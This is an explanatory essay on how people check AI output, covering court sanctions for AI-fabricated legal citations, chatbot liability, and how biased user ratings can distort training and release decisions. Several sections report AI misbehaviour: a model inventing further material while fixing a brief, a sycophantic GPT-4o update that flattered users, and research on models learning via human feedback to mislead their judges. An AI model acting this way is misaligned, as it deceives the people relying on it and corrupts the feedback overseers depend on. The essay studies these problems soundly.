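The second lawyer, Timothy Murphy, was the local counsel that the court required because Brigandi was not licensed in Oregon. Murphy told reporters that he "did not write, review, research, sign or submit the briefs". Clarke treated this lack of involvement as the violation and made Murphy pay $14,206 of the fees. Clarke added that local counsel do not ordinarily have to confirm the lead lawyer's citations, so Murphy was liable for exercising no oversight at all, rather than for missing the fakes.

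Other lawyers have fared better by admitting their mistakes. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) describes another Oregon case in which a firm promptly acknowledged two fake citations and took steps that satisfied the court. The size of a penalty therefore doesn't reliably show how little a lawyer checked, because it also depends on what the lawyer did after someone found the error.

### Checks that stopped too early

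Some lawyers get into trouble even though someone checked an earlier draft. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (2026) quotes a Louisiana ruling about a brief a lawyer drafted with Claude. A sceptical law clerk checked the draft and found problems. The lawyer relied on Claude to fix them and did not properly check the new version, in which Claude had made up more material.

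A quick search shows whether a cited case exists, but not whether it supports the argument. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* reports on LNU v. Blanche, in which a federal appeals court suspended two immigration lawyers in June 2026 over nonexistent cases and fabricated quotations. The court wrote that it is not enough to confirm that the AI's citations are real and roughly on the right subject. A competent lawyer "must also read and reason", which takes far longer than a search.

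Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who cited real cases but attributed nonexistent quotations to them. After learning of the problem, he removed the quotation marks but left his inaccurate account of the cases in place. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. The court fined him $2,500. His case doesn't show that the training was useless, because colleagues who caught their errors before filing would not appear in a ruling.

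### Counting the failures that courts found

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of rulings in which a court addressed a party's use of AI-hallucinated material, usually fake citations. Blanchard and colleagues report that it listed 1,434 cases on 14 May 2026. By 10 October it listed 2,184, an increase of about five a day, though some additions may be older rulings.

Of the 1,492 American entries that Vaquill (2026) analysed, 885 (59%) involved people representing themselves and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. Entries involving lawyers rose from four in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 by early October 2026. Some of these rulings contain only a warning. The median amount was $3,000 among the 158 with a financial penalty or fee award above $1.

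These numbers cannot show how often lawyers fail to check, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI, how many drafts contained a fake citation, or how many fakes went unnoticed. Consider two imaginary ways of reaching 360 entries, about this year's total, assuming that courts expose half of the fakes that lawyers file:

| | Drafts with a fake citation | Share that lawyers correct | Fakes filed | Fakes exposed |
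|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful lawyers | 18,000 | 96% | 720 | 360 |
| Less careful lawyers | 2,000 | 64% | 720 | 360 |

The database would look the same in both cases. The rise in recorded cases since 2023 is also ambiguous. Lawyers may be checking less, but more of them may also be using AI, and opponents may have become more alert to fakes. Charlotin has built a tool that checks references automatically. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) notes that the database is crowd-sourced, so publicity could also bring in more reports.

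The split between lawyers and people representing themselves has the same weakness. Lay people may check less, but they may also use AI for more of their filings or lack access to a good legal database. Calculating a rate for each group would require looking up every citation in a random sample of filings and identifying which filings involved AI.

The database is still enough to refute the claim that people always check AI output when the stakes are high. It shows that lawyers sometimes fail to check even when they are personally accountable, checking is easy, and an opponent has a motive to find errors. But the database can't show that lawyers are less careful than doctors, because opponents search for lawyers' mistakes and judges describe them in public rulings, whereas a wrong sentence in a patient's notes may never be noticed.

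### A customer who relied on a chatbot

By contrast, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia placed responsibility on the company that supplied the AI's answer. Jake Moffatt was booking a flight after his grandmother's death in November 2022, and the chatbot on the airline's website suggested that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. Employees later told him that this was not allowed.

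Moffatt could easily have checked the chatbot's answer. DWW's *BC Tribunal Finds Air Canada Liable for Inaccurate Advice* says the answer included a link to a page with the correct policy. But he had little reason to doubt what the airline's own website told him about its fares. According to Business Law Today, the tribunal thought consumers cannot be expected to double-check one part of a website against another.

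*Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man because its chatbot provided inaccurate information* (Thompson, 2024) reports that the tribunal found Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages. Blanchard and colleagues note that the tribunal also rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity.

In each ruling, responsibility fell on whoever presented the AI's output to someone else as reliable, whether that was the lawyers addressing a court or Air Canada addressing a customer. Ease of checking does not explain why the lawyers lost and Moffatt won, since opening a link is easier than looking up a case.

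There is also a practical argument for making the company check. If 1,000 customers ask about the same policy, the airline can correct the answer once, while each customer would have to check it separately. The airline also knows its own policy. A ruling like this gives companies a reason to test their chatbots, but it also gives customers who rely on the ruling slightly less reason to check answers themselves.

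The decision is narrow. It came from a tribunal, not a court, and concerned a company's chatbot answering a question about the company's own policy. Someone who instead asks a general-purpose chatbot about a rash may have no practical way to recover losses caused by a wrong answer.

### Clinicians who sign AI-assisted work

Clinicians who sign an AI-drafted note are closer to the lawyers' position than to Moffatt's. *Clinical AI liability lands on you, not the vendor* (Silvertooth, 2026) argues that vendors deliberately use their terms of service to make clinicians responsible for errors. Silvertooth is a psychiatrist who has served on Texas Medical Board expert panels. The panels asked what the doctor knew and documented, and what a reasonably prudent doctor would have done, but never whether the software came with a disclaimer.

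In Silvertooth's opinion, a real review requires a framework, the patient's records, enough time to compare them with the output, and the authority to reach a different conclusion. Without these, a signature is "symbolic oversight" that moves liability to the clinician without making the output safer.

The cost-benefit model supports part of this argument. Liability gives clinicians more reason to check, but it doesn't make checking quicker. A doctor who can't see the relevant records will also miss many errors, however worried they are. The accountability experiments gave mixed results too, even though their participants could check the aid.

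LoDuca and Murphy are poor comparisons for such a doctor. LoDuca could have read the cases he cited, and Murphy chose to leave the briefs to someone else. A doctor with a full waiting room may have had no realistic chance to review the finished note properly. Holding that doctor responsible may compensate a patient, but it is less likely to prevent further errors.

Silvertooth's essay is an opinion piece and cites no malpractice ruling over an AI-drafted note. A vendor's contract with a clinic doesn't settle how a court would divide responsibility if a patient sued both. Silvertooth advises health technology companies and investors on physician liability, so has a professional interest in the subject.

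Silvertooth wants vendors to accept some of the risk by agreeing to cover clinicians' losses when the vendors' tools fail. Vendors would then have more reason to reduce errors and to make the remaining ones easier to find. But clinicians would bear less of the loss, so they could have less incentive to check unless they remained responsible for reviews they had the time and records to do.

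## What user feedback from different settings measures

AI companies learn about many of their models' mistakes from users, who can rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, edit a draft before using it, or say which of two answers they prefer. Users may give this feedback without checking the answer, whereas courts learn that a citation is fake because somebody looks it up.

Companies use this feedback both to choose between models and to train them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes both uses. Before a release, OpenAI runs an A/B test in which it gives the new version to a small number of users and looks at their ratings, their side-by-side preferences and how they use it. During training, the model writes answers to a prompt, several "reward signals" score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. One common reward signal is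 a preference model, a second AI trained on people's choices to predict which answer people would prefer. When people correct an AI's labels for documents or images, developers can also train later models on the corrected labels.

If users approve of a mistake, their approval can count in the model's favor both when the company decides what to release and when it trains the next version.

### How much an approval reveals

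Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of outputs in two settings, and users approve every output unless they catch an error. In the careful setting, they check 90% of outputs and a check finds 80% of errors. In the casual setting, they check 10% and a check finds 40%. (The figures are invented, and the careful setting need not be a clinic.) The approval rate is

1 − p × q × d

where p is the error rate, q the checking rate and d the detection rate.

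| | Careful setting | Casual setting |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate (p) | 10% | 10% |
| Share of errors that users catch (q × d) | 72% | 4% |
| Disapproval (p × q × d) | 7.2% | 0.4% |
| Approval | 92.8% | 99.6% |
| Disapproval ÷ (q × d) | 10% | 10% |

The model looks much better in the casual setting, although it makes as many mistakes there. Casual users would give 96% approval to a model that was always wrong, which is more than careful users give a model that is right 90% of the time. Dividing the disapproval rate by q × d gives the true error rate in both settings.

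In this example, an output has a 90% chance of being right before anyone rates it. A careful user's approval raises that to 97%, but a casual user's approval raises it only to 90.4%. A disapproval is equally informative in both settings, because users in the example disapprove only when they have caught an error.

Comparisons between two answers have the same weakness. Suppose one answer is right and the other wrong, and users who don't catch the error choose at random. Careful users would pick the right answer 86% of the time and casual users 52%. If the wrong answer is more appealing, so that 60% of the users who miss the error prefer it, careful users would still pick the right answer 83% of the time, but casual users only 42%. Training on the casual users' choices would then push the model towards the wrong answer.

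Collecting more ratings does not fix that bias, though it can reveal smaller differences between models. If a new version cut the error rate from 10% to 5%, a company would need roughly 600 ratings of each version in the careful setting, and nearly 12,000 of each in the casual one, to have a good chance of detecting the improvement.

### When the correction fails

Dividing by q × d works only if users never reject a correct output and those who rate are typical. Neither condition is likely to hold. The table shows the estimates this correction would give if the true error rate were still 10%.

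| What users do | Estimate, careful setting | Estimate, casual setting |
|---|---|---|
| Reject only the errors they catch, and all rate | 10% | 10% |
| Also reject 1% of correct outputs | 11.3% | 32.5% |
| Are five times as likely to rate after catching an error | 39% | 49% |

False alarms do the most damage in the casual setting, where they outnumber the errors that users catch. If a company knows the share of correct outputs that users reject, f, it can allow for them:

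p = (disapproval − f) ÷ (q × d − f)

With f at 1%, this again gives 10% in both settings. But if the company set f at 1.2%, it would estimate an error rate of only 3.6% in the casual setting. When people catch very few errors, no formula can reliably estimate the error rate from their ratings.

The correction also assumes that people check outputs at random. If casual users check the 10% of outputs that look most doubtful, and those are wrong twice as often as average, the estimated error rate doubles to 20%.

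People also reject correct answers for reasons unrelated to accuracy. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 29,347 responses from 21 models that 1,396 people rated in late 2023. Before rating them, these people gave "factual and informative" responses an average importance of 88.7 out of 100. Yet among answers to the same prompt, length, formatting and the wording of refusals predicted ratings at least as well as text measures designed to capture qualities such as factuality. A low rating may therefore be a complaint about length, though the result doesn't show that people ignored accuracy, because such measures don't establish whether a statement is true.

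Edits are also ambiguous evidence of scrutiny. Some doctors edited faulty drafts but left the errors in, and some small-business owners rewrote drafts to sound like themselves.

### Asking people to supply the right answer

The way a company collects feedback can also change how many errors people report. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bias in the Loop* with 2,784 online workers in the United States. Each worker saw ten tables from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions and had to say whether a figure beside each table was right. An AI had supposedly extracted the figures from the tables, but the researchers had chosen them. The researchers analysed responses to the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure. The numbers here come from the preprint; *Harvard Data Science Review* published the paper in April 2026.

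Half of the workers, chosen at random, had to type the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong. They marked fewer figures as wrong than the other workers did, so they accepted more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. These effects roughly cancelled out, with accuracy at 68% with the requirement and 66% without it, and the regression analysis showed no difference.

Requiring workers to enter the right figure made reporting an error more work. A worker who suspected a mistake but couldn't find the right figure had a reason to click "correct". Others may have gone back to the table and found that the AI's figure was right, which would explain the drop in false alarms. Either way, a company that added a compulsory correction box would see fewer complaints without having improved its AI.

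The value of the box depends partly on how common errors are. More than half of the figures in the analysis were wrong. If only 2% had been wrong, avoiding false alarms would have mattered more for overall accuracy, and the requirement might have raised accuracy while letting more errors through.

Beck and colleagues suggest that one group of people should judge the AI's output and another should correct what the first group flags. The first group can then reject an output as easily as approve it, but the company has to pay a second group, and two people have to read each flagged item. This arrangement suits paid labelling better than hospital work, where the doctor who spots an error usually has to fix it immediately.

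The workers' success also depended heavily on the kind of error. They caught 82% of figures with a typing mistake, such as two digits swapped, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of figures that broke one of the definitions in the instructions. Everyone had to judge every figure, so these differences probably reflect the detection rate more than the checking rate. In one table, only 21% of workers accepted a correct AI figure when seeing why it was right required specialist knowledge of emissions accounting, so the false-alarm rate can be far above 1% on hard material.

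Offering a £0.75 bonus to the most accurate tenth of workers made no clear difference. Workers may have already been trying hard, or may have thought the bonus was out of reach.

Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. A week earlier, 1,230 of the workers had answered a survey about AI, and those with a less favourable view of it missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall. This is a correlation, but if a company relies on volunteers for feedback and the people who like AI are the keenest to volunteer, they will overlook more mistakes than typical users would. Beck and colleagues raise the same concern about AI researchers who evaluate AI systems.

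### Experts who apply different standards

For many outputs, unlike those discussed so far, careful experts disagree about whether the output is right or wrong. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot responses to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and ADHD. After spending 90 minutes going through the scales and practising together, each psychiatrist rated every response on a five-point scale for eight qualities, including correctness, empathy and potential harm.

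The psychiatrists agreed very little in their ratings. The intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the responses, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight qualities. Values below 0.40 conventionally count as poor. The psychiatrists disagreed modestly more about responses to suicidal thoughts than about responses to ADHD (an average deviation of 0.60 of a point compared with 0.46).

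The psychiatrists disagreed most about boundaries, or how clearly the chatbot acknowledged its limits. One gave 332 of the 360 responses a score of 2, explaining in an interview that a high score required the chatbot to remind the user explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional, which few responses did. Without that explanation, the ratings would look like those of someone clicking without reading. Another psychiatrist thought it was enough for the chatbot to suggest professional help without claiming to offer therapy, and gave scores of 3, 4 and 5. If 3 were the pass mark, the error rate would be at least 92% by the first psychiatrist's standard and about zero by the second's.

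Adjusting for how much people check outputs cannot settle which rate is right. Averaging the scores does not help either, because the average may not match any psychiatrist's standard, as Jafari and colleagues point out. A developer has to choose a standard openly, or keep the ratings separate and report how much they differ.

Three people can't show how much psychiatrists in general disagree. Measured agreement also tends to be lower when the responses are similar in quality, because there are fewer real differences to detect. The paper describes 5 as the best score on every scale in one place and as the most harmful score on the harm scales in another, so its account of who saw the most danger is hard to follow. The disagreement about boundaries does not depend on these problems. Experts can look up a labetalol dose or a legal citation, so the correction still makes sense in those cases.

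Someone still has to choose a standard when an AI replaces the experts. Baek, Hur and Kim (2026), in *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making*, had four AI models score recommendations for treating diabetes. Without a marking guide, average scores stayed between 74 and 78 out of 100 on all seven questions. When the models had a guide for each patient that three senior diabetes specialists had validated, the score gap between stronger and weaker recommendations was 1.8 to 5.1 times as wide.

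### Training on approval that nobody checked

A 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, shows how giving users' approval too much weight can make a model noticeably more sycophantic. After OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April, the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

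The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment and did not publish separate tests of each change, so outsiders cannot tell how much the ratings contributed.

Users' approval misled OpenAI again when it decided whether to release the update. A/B tests suggested that users liked the new version. Most of the company's evaluations also looked good, but none of those it required before release tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, and later described the decision as "the wrong call". It has since committed to blocking a release over problems with a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look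 good.

OpenAI also notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. This fits the worked example, where disapproval is strong evidence of an error but approval is weak evidence of correctness. A training process that rewards approval, however, treats the two as equally informative.

Anthropic's data on its own users show a similar problem. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", in which Claude might distort someone's beliefs, make value judgements for them or take over personal decisions. Examples include confirming a conspiracy theory or writing every message a user sends to a partner. In a sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for each of the three kinds got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

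Ratings were well below average when the conversation contained signs that people had actually acted against their own values or judgement, for instance by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. But people who had apparently adopted a false belief still gave more thumbs-up ratings than average. People who don't know they have been misled have no reason to complain, and the same is true of any error a user fails to catch.

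The low ratings are partly a result of the method, because the classifier counted expressions of regret as one sign of harm. The ratings also applied to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply. Anthropic adds that people who give ratings may not be typical users and are more likely to rate very good or very bad conversations.

Popular but harmful answers do not automatically make a trained model worse. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, generated up to 32 answers to each, and had the preference model choose among them. The answers it chose were disempowering about as often as the generated answers overall. It therefore did not favour disempowering answers, as users appeared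 to, but it did not make them less frequent either.

Before the GPT-4o episode, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had tried to demonstrate the wider danger in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of training on human preferences. They paid people to judge the models' outputs, allowing three minutes for each answer to a question about a long story and ten for each computer program. The share of outputs that people approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, but the share that was correct barely rose.

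The judges had also become worse at spotting mistakes. In one version of the story task, they approved 41% of the wrong answers before the model was trained and 65% afterwards, so the detection rate d fell from 59% to 35%. If training can lower d, a company has to measure it again for each new model. With a true error rate of 10%, users who checked everything would disapprove of 3.5% of outputs at the lower detection rate. Dividing by the old rate of 59% would give an estimated error rate of 5.9%.

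Later work casts doubt on how far the experiment represents normal training. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* reports that the training software had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model, which scored the answers, was not given the stories. In a rerun that fixed these faults in one version of the story task and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. The rerun did not include human judges or retraining on the other tasks.

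A reward model without access to the story, like a user who can't check an answer, can only reward the answer for sounding right. When the reviewers kept the newer model but hid the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it did not fall as it had originally. Training on unchecked approval may therefore make a model neither more accurate nor more misleading. The reviewers accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people, and that this has happened in real products trained on users' ratings. They doubt only that the 2024 experiment shows how large the effect is when paid annotators provide the feedback.

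### Finding out who checked

A company could start by recording the setting and the user's role with each rating. It should ask about the task instead of guessing from the account type, since many of the Romanian hospital staff wrote clinical documents with ordinary ChatGPT. Dividing the ratings this way leaves fewer in each group, which makes rare errors harder to see. A job title combined with a workplace can also identify someone, so the company should use broad categories and let users decline to answer.

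The company could also ask whether and how the user checked the answer. The method matters because some people count asking the same chatbot again as a check. The company has much better reason to trust approval from a user who reports running the code or opening a drug reference. Chen and colleagues found that people's specific comments, such as a request for shorter answers, were a better guide to how they weighed length in their ratings than their general priorities were. Questions about specific actions may likewise work better than asking people whether they are careful.

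Every extra question means fewer people respond, and the question itself may prompt users to check the output. Asking only a random sample of users, after they submit their rating, limits both problems. Professionals in particular may still exaggerate how much they checked, so employers should not see individual answers, and the company should not promise more confidentiality than the law allows.

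Logs of behaviour avoid some of the exaggeration. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that measuring satisfaction and confidence cannot adequately replace measuring whether people rely on an AI appropriately. They suggest recording whether people consult sources, revise the answer or return to the model repeatedly. They cite an experiment, presented at the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, in which Liu and colleagues planted plausible false information in a model's responses while people solved quizzes, summarised articles and planned trips. Liu and colleagues recorded behaviour such as copying and pasting, how deeply people engaged with the text and how often they referred back to it.

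Such traces need careful interpretation because they miss checks made elsewhere and time spent is a poor guide to scrutiny. Workers in Beck and colleagues' study spent an average of 54 seconds on tables with a wrong figure and 55 seconds on tables with a right one. Collecting traces is also a form of surveillance, particularly if it extends to other websites or if managers can see the results. A company could record that a user opened a source without storing what they read, and it should ask permission before tracking them outside its own product.

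Later outcomes can be more informative than user feedback. A hospital could record whether a doctor later reversed an AI-assisted diagnosis, and a software company could record whether programmers had to undo a change. But these outcomes take time to appear, have other causes, and don't reveal errors that nobody discovers. Linking ratings to medical records also requires consent and strong data protection. A company that already suspects serious harm can't wait for outcomes to confirm it.

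Users' later satisfaction is a poor substitute for measuring outcomes. OpenAI says in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the rollback, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when users come to regret what they did, but it would not help the Claude users who adopted a false belief and remained pleased with the conversation.

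### Measuring errors directly

A company can have experts check a random sample of outputs instead of inferring the error rate from ratings. About 385 outputs from one setting would be enough to measure a 10% error rate to within three percentage points. At 15 minutes per output, this would take about 96 hours of expert time per setting. The sample must include outputs that nobody rated, or it will have the same bias as the ratings.

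An audit also shows what share of errors users catch. If auditors found 100 errors among 1,000 outputs that casual users had rated, and the users had disapproved of four of those 100, q × d would be about 4%. But auditors may disagree, as the psychiatrists did, so they need a written standard, and at least two of them should judge a share of the outputs. They may also have to read private conversations, which requires getting permission and removing identifying details. The company can't make the data completely anonymous, because if an auditor finds a dangerous error, someone has to be able to warn the person who received it.

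When errors are rare, an audit finds too few of them to measure how well users catch them. A company can instead plant known errors and count how many users report. This estimates q × d in one step, without anyone observing the checks. Beck and colleagues' experiment works much like this, although the workers knew judging the figures was their job.

Their results also show why the seeded errors have to resemble real ones. Suppose 10% of a model's outputs contain a mistake, every mistake breaks a definition, and users who check everything catch 31% of them. Those users would disapprove of 3.1% of outputs. If the company had seeded only typing mistakes, of which users catch 82%, it would divide 3.1% by 82% and estimate an error rate of 3.8%.

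Estimates of the error rate are less precise in casual settings, where users catch fewer of the seeded errors. If users caught 72 of 100 seeded errors, the company in the worked example could place the true error rate between about 9% and 11.5%. If they caught only four, it could only place the rate between about 4% and 25%. Seeding many more errors would narrow the range, but it could also make users more alert than usual, unless the company added them slowly, as Evans and colleagues did with their mammograms.

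Seeded errors are also the riskiest of these methods. A hospital should plant them only in simulated cases or where a reliable safeguard keeps them from affecting a patient's treatment. Staff should know that the hospital does this, though not when, and managers should not use the results to punish individuals. Home users have no colleague or pharmacist to catch a planted error, so a company should never put one in a real answer about someone's health. It could recruit volunteers, use harmless questions and correct each error immediately, but volunteers who know they are being studied may check more than they usually do.

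### Combining feedback from different settings

Even with good measurements, a company can mislead itself by pooling ratings from different settings. In the worked example, approval would be 96.2% if half of the ratings came from each setting. If casual users later supplied 90% of the ratings, approval would rise to 98.9% although the model had not changed. A company that was gaining customers faster at home than in hospitals could mistake this rise for an improvement in the model.

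A safer method is to estimate each setting's error rate separately, then weight the results by how many outputs each setting produces and how much harm an error does there. How much a wrong dose should count relative to a wrong recipe is a value judgement, which the company should make openly. The correction also magnifies noise. One disapproval in the careful setting represents about 1.4 errors, while one in the casual setting represents 25, so a few accidental or malicious clicks could distort the result.

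Discarding the casual ratings, though simpler, would adapt the model to the people who check its outputs most. Users who can't check would have even less influence over the model, although they have the least protection when it is wrong. An audit can count the errors these users receive without relying on them to notice.

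## Matching trust to reliability in each setting

A company that knows how often its AI is wrong in each setting still has to help users tell wrong answers from right ones. In practice, calibrated trust means following an AI more often when it is right than when it is wrong. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) measured this in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* by having people answer a question alone, see an AI's advice and answer again. The researchers then took the cases where the first answer differed from the AI's and divided the rate at which people followed good advice by the rate for bad advice. A ratio of one means people cannot tell good advice from bad.

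Lowering trust uniformly does not raise that ratio. Suppose a user initially disagrees with 100 of an AI's answers, and the AI is right in 80 of those cases.

| How the user responds | Wrong answers followed (of 20) | Right answers rejected (of 80) | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows 90% of all answers | 18 | 8 | 26 |
| Follows 60% of all answers | 12 | 32 | 44 |
| Follows 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones | 10 | 8 | 18 |

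The more distrustful user in the second row avoids six cases of overreliance but adds 24 of underreliance. That is worthwhile only if following a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as rejecting a right one. For an AI that is wrong 2% of the time, the harm would have to be more than 49 times as great, which is possible for some drug doses but unlikely for recipes.

### Making people hesitate

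Many chatbots display a permanent warning that they can make mistakes. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested such a warning on 186 medical students. The students chose between two diagnoses for each of three written cases, then read an argument for the other diagnosis, which they were told came from ChatGPT. They changed their answer 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

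This result is less damning than the title suggests. The students rarely followed the advice in either group, so a warning could not reduce deference much. The estimate is also too imprecise to rule out the warning halving or doubling the odds of a student changing diagnosis. The researchers wrote each case to fit both diagnoses, so changing one's mind was not a mistake. The trial therefore tested whether a warning made students less willing to take advice, not whether it helped them catch errors.

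Bo and colleagues found more room for improvement. They asked 400 online workers to answer two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and to count by eye the contents of jars in two photographs. Some saw GPT-4o's advice unchanged. Others saw it with a reminder to verify it, with uncertain words highlighted, or without the final answer, which they had to work out from the AI's reasoning. The table shows the results for the logic questions.

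| Form of the advice | Followed when right | Followed when wrong | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Final answer left out | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

Only the reminder significantly improved the ratio. Highlighting and leaving out the answer reduced overreliance. But people also followed less of the good advice, though those drops could be due to chance.

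The advice in this experiment was wrong about half the time. If it had been right on 95% of the questions where people disagreed with it, and people had behaved the same way, they would have correctly decided whether to follow unchanged advice 65% of the time. That figure would have been 70% with the reminder, 58% with the answer left out and just over half with highlighting. A remedy that reduces overreliance in the laboratory could therefore make decisions worse when the AI is accurate.

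The reminder did not significantly improve the ratio for the jars, and none of the three remedies made people's final answers detectably more accurate on either task. Participants had answered only 36% of the logic questions correctly on their own, so rejecting bad advice often left them with a different wrong answer. Their confidence on those questions was also a poor guide to whether they had decided well, because it rose more after a bad decision about whether to follow the AI than after a good one.

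### Sources, explanations and known weak spots

Other remedies try to reduce the effort of checking (c). A link to a source does this, but an explanation may only make an answer more convincing. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, compared the two by giving 308 Americans hard factual questions, along with answers from a fictional AI called Theta.

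| What came with the AI's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Kim and colleagues picked questions that most people get wrong, so when answers came without explanations or sources, people agreed with wrong ones more than right ones. Explanations made people agree with the AI more in general. Sources made them agree more when it was right and less when it was wrong, which is what calibrated trust requires. But when a wrong answer came with both an explanation and sources, people agreed with it almost as often as when it came with neither. A company that adds links to a long, persuasive answer may therefore do little to stop people from accepting it when it is wrong.

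People clicked a source for only 28% of the wrong answers that came with sources alone. Assuming everyone who rejected a wrong answer because of the sources had clicked one, more than a third of the people who clicked changed their minds. Opening a source may therefore be quite an effective check for those who do it.

It would probably work less well in ordinary use. In the experiment, the researchers had prompted a chatbot to defend wrong answers, but its sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so they often contradicted those answers. A chatbot that takes a mistake from a web page will cite a page that repeats the mistake. Ordinary users may also click much less, since Pew's browsing records show people opening a link in Google's AI summaries in only 1% of visits.

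People can spot some errors without an outside source. Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People agreed with these answers less often than with wrong answers whose explanations were consistent. Kim and colleagues suggest that chatbots could highlight such contradictions for users.

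A developer can also tell people which kinds of cases an AI handles badly. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested this with 225 online workers who judged hotel reviews, satellite images or photographs of birds. One group worked alone, a second had an AI they were told was 90% accurate, and a third had the same AI plus notes giving its much lower accuracy on certain kinds of items, such as very short reviews.

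In the review and bird tasks, people with these notes did better than people without an AI, but not significantly better than people who had the AI without notes. In the satellite image task, where people were already about 90% accurate by themselves, the notes made no difference. Blanchard and colleagues describe the notes as improving error verification and appropriate reliance in all three tasks, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

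The notes covered six kinds of item and clearly helped with only one, a pair of woodpecker species. People could tell these birds apart unaided, did worse when they saw the AI's answer without a note, and recovered when a note told them the AI was unreliable on these birds. Knowing that the AI did poorly on short hotel reviews did not help, probably because people had no better way to judge them. Most of the overall gain came from people relying on the AI more for the items without notes.

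Notes like these should therefore suit professionals better than the public. A radiologist who learns that a tool often misses faint tumours can search the images again for them, while a person at home who learns that a chatbot is unreliable about rashes still does not know what their rash is.

### Deciding first, and earning a bonus for it

Cognitive forcing designs make people think before they can accept an answer. In an early test included in Blanchard and colleagues' review, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) used decisions about nutrition and concluded that these designs can reduce overreliance.

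Newer results are less encouraging. Bo and colleagues point out that answering alone before seeing advice is a form of cognitive forcing. All their participants did this, yet those given unchanged advice still followed it more than half the time when it was wrong. In the skin-image experiment, diagnosing before rather than after seeing the advice made no detectable difference to final accuracy.

Making people do more work can also lead them to ignore good advice. When Bo and colleagues left the final number out of the advice about the jars, participants had to do the last calculation themselves. The share who moved their answers at all towards good advice fell from 91% to 67%. Some may have decided the calculation wasn't worth the trouble.

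A better approach may be to use work that people have to do anyway. Rahdari and colleagues presented a chatbot to clinicians as a specialist who needed a formal clinical note, and the clinicians engaged with it more deeply than when they typed short questions. Doctors already write such notes when they refer a patient. But the study included only 12 clinicians and did not establish whether they caught more errors.

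Employers could instead pay people for independent work. In Holstein and colleagues' model, the bonus that removes the temptation to defer equals the cost of the effort divided by the person's chance of being right. For the user in the earlier example, whose effort costs £1 and who is right 80% of the time, the bonus is £1.25. An employer would rarely know either the cost of the effort or the person's chance of being right.

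Holstein and colleagues' image experiment shows how such a scheme can go wrong. The general bonus paid for correct answers even when they matched the AI's. With this bonus, people chose to solve an image and then entered the AI's answer 45% of the time, up from 17% without a bonus. The bonus limited to images on which the AI was unsure also increased this behavior, to 32%, but it helped more than the general bonus, raising accuracy from 49.9% to 57.3% on images that people usually classify better than the AI.

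The targeted bonus also made the work more mentally demanding, and people finished fewer images in the five minutes allowed. Multiplying the average number of images by the average accuracy gives about 15 correct answers per person with the targeted bonus, 16 without a bonus and 17 with the general bonus. A clinic with a queue of patients would have to weigh the gain in accuracy against the lost time.

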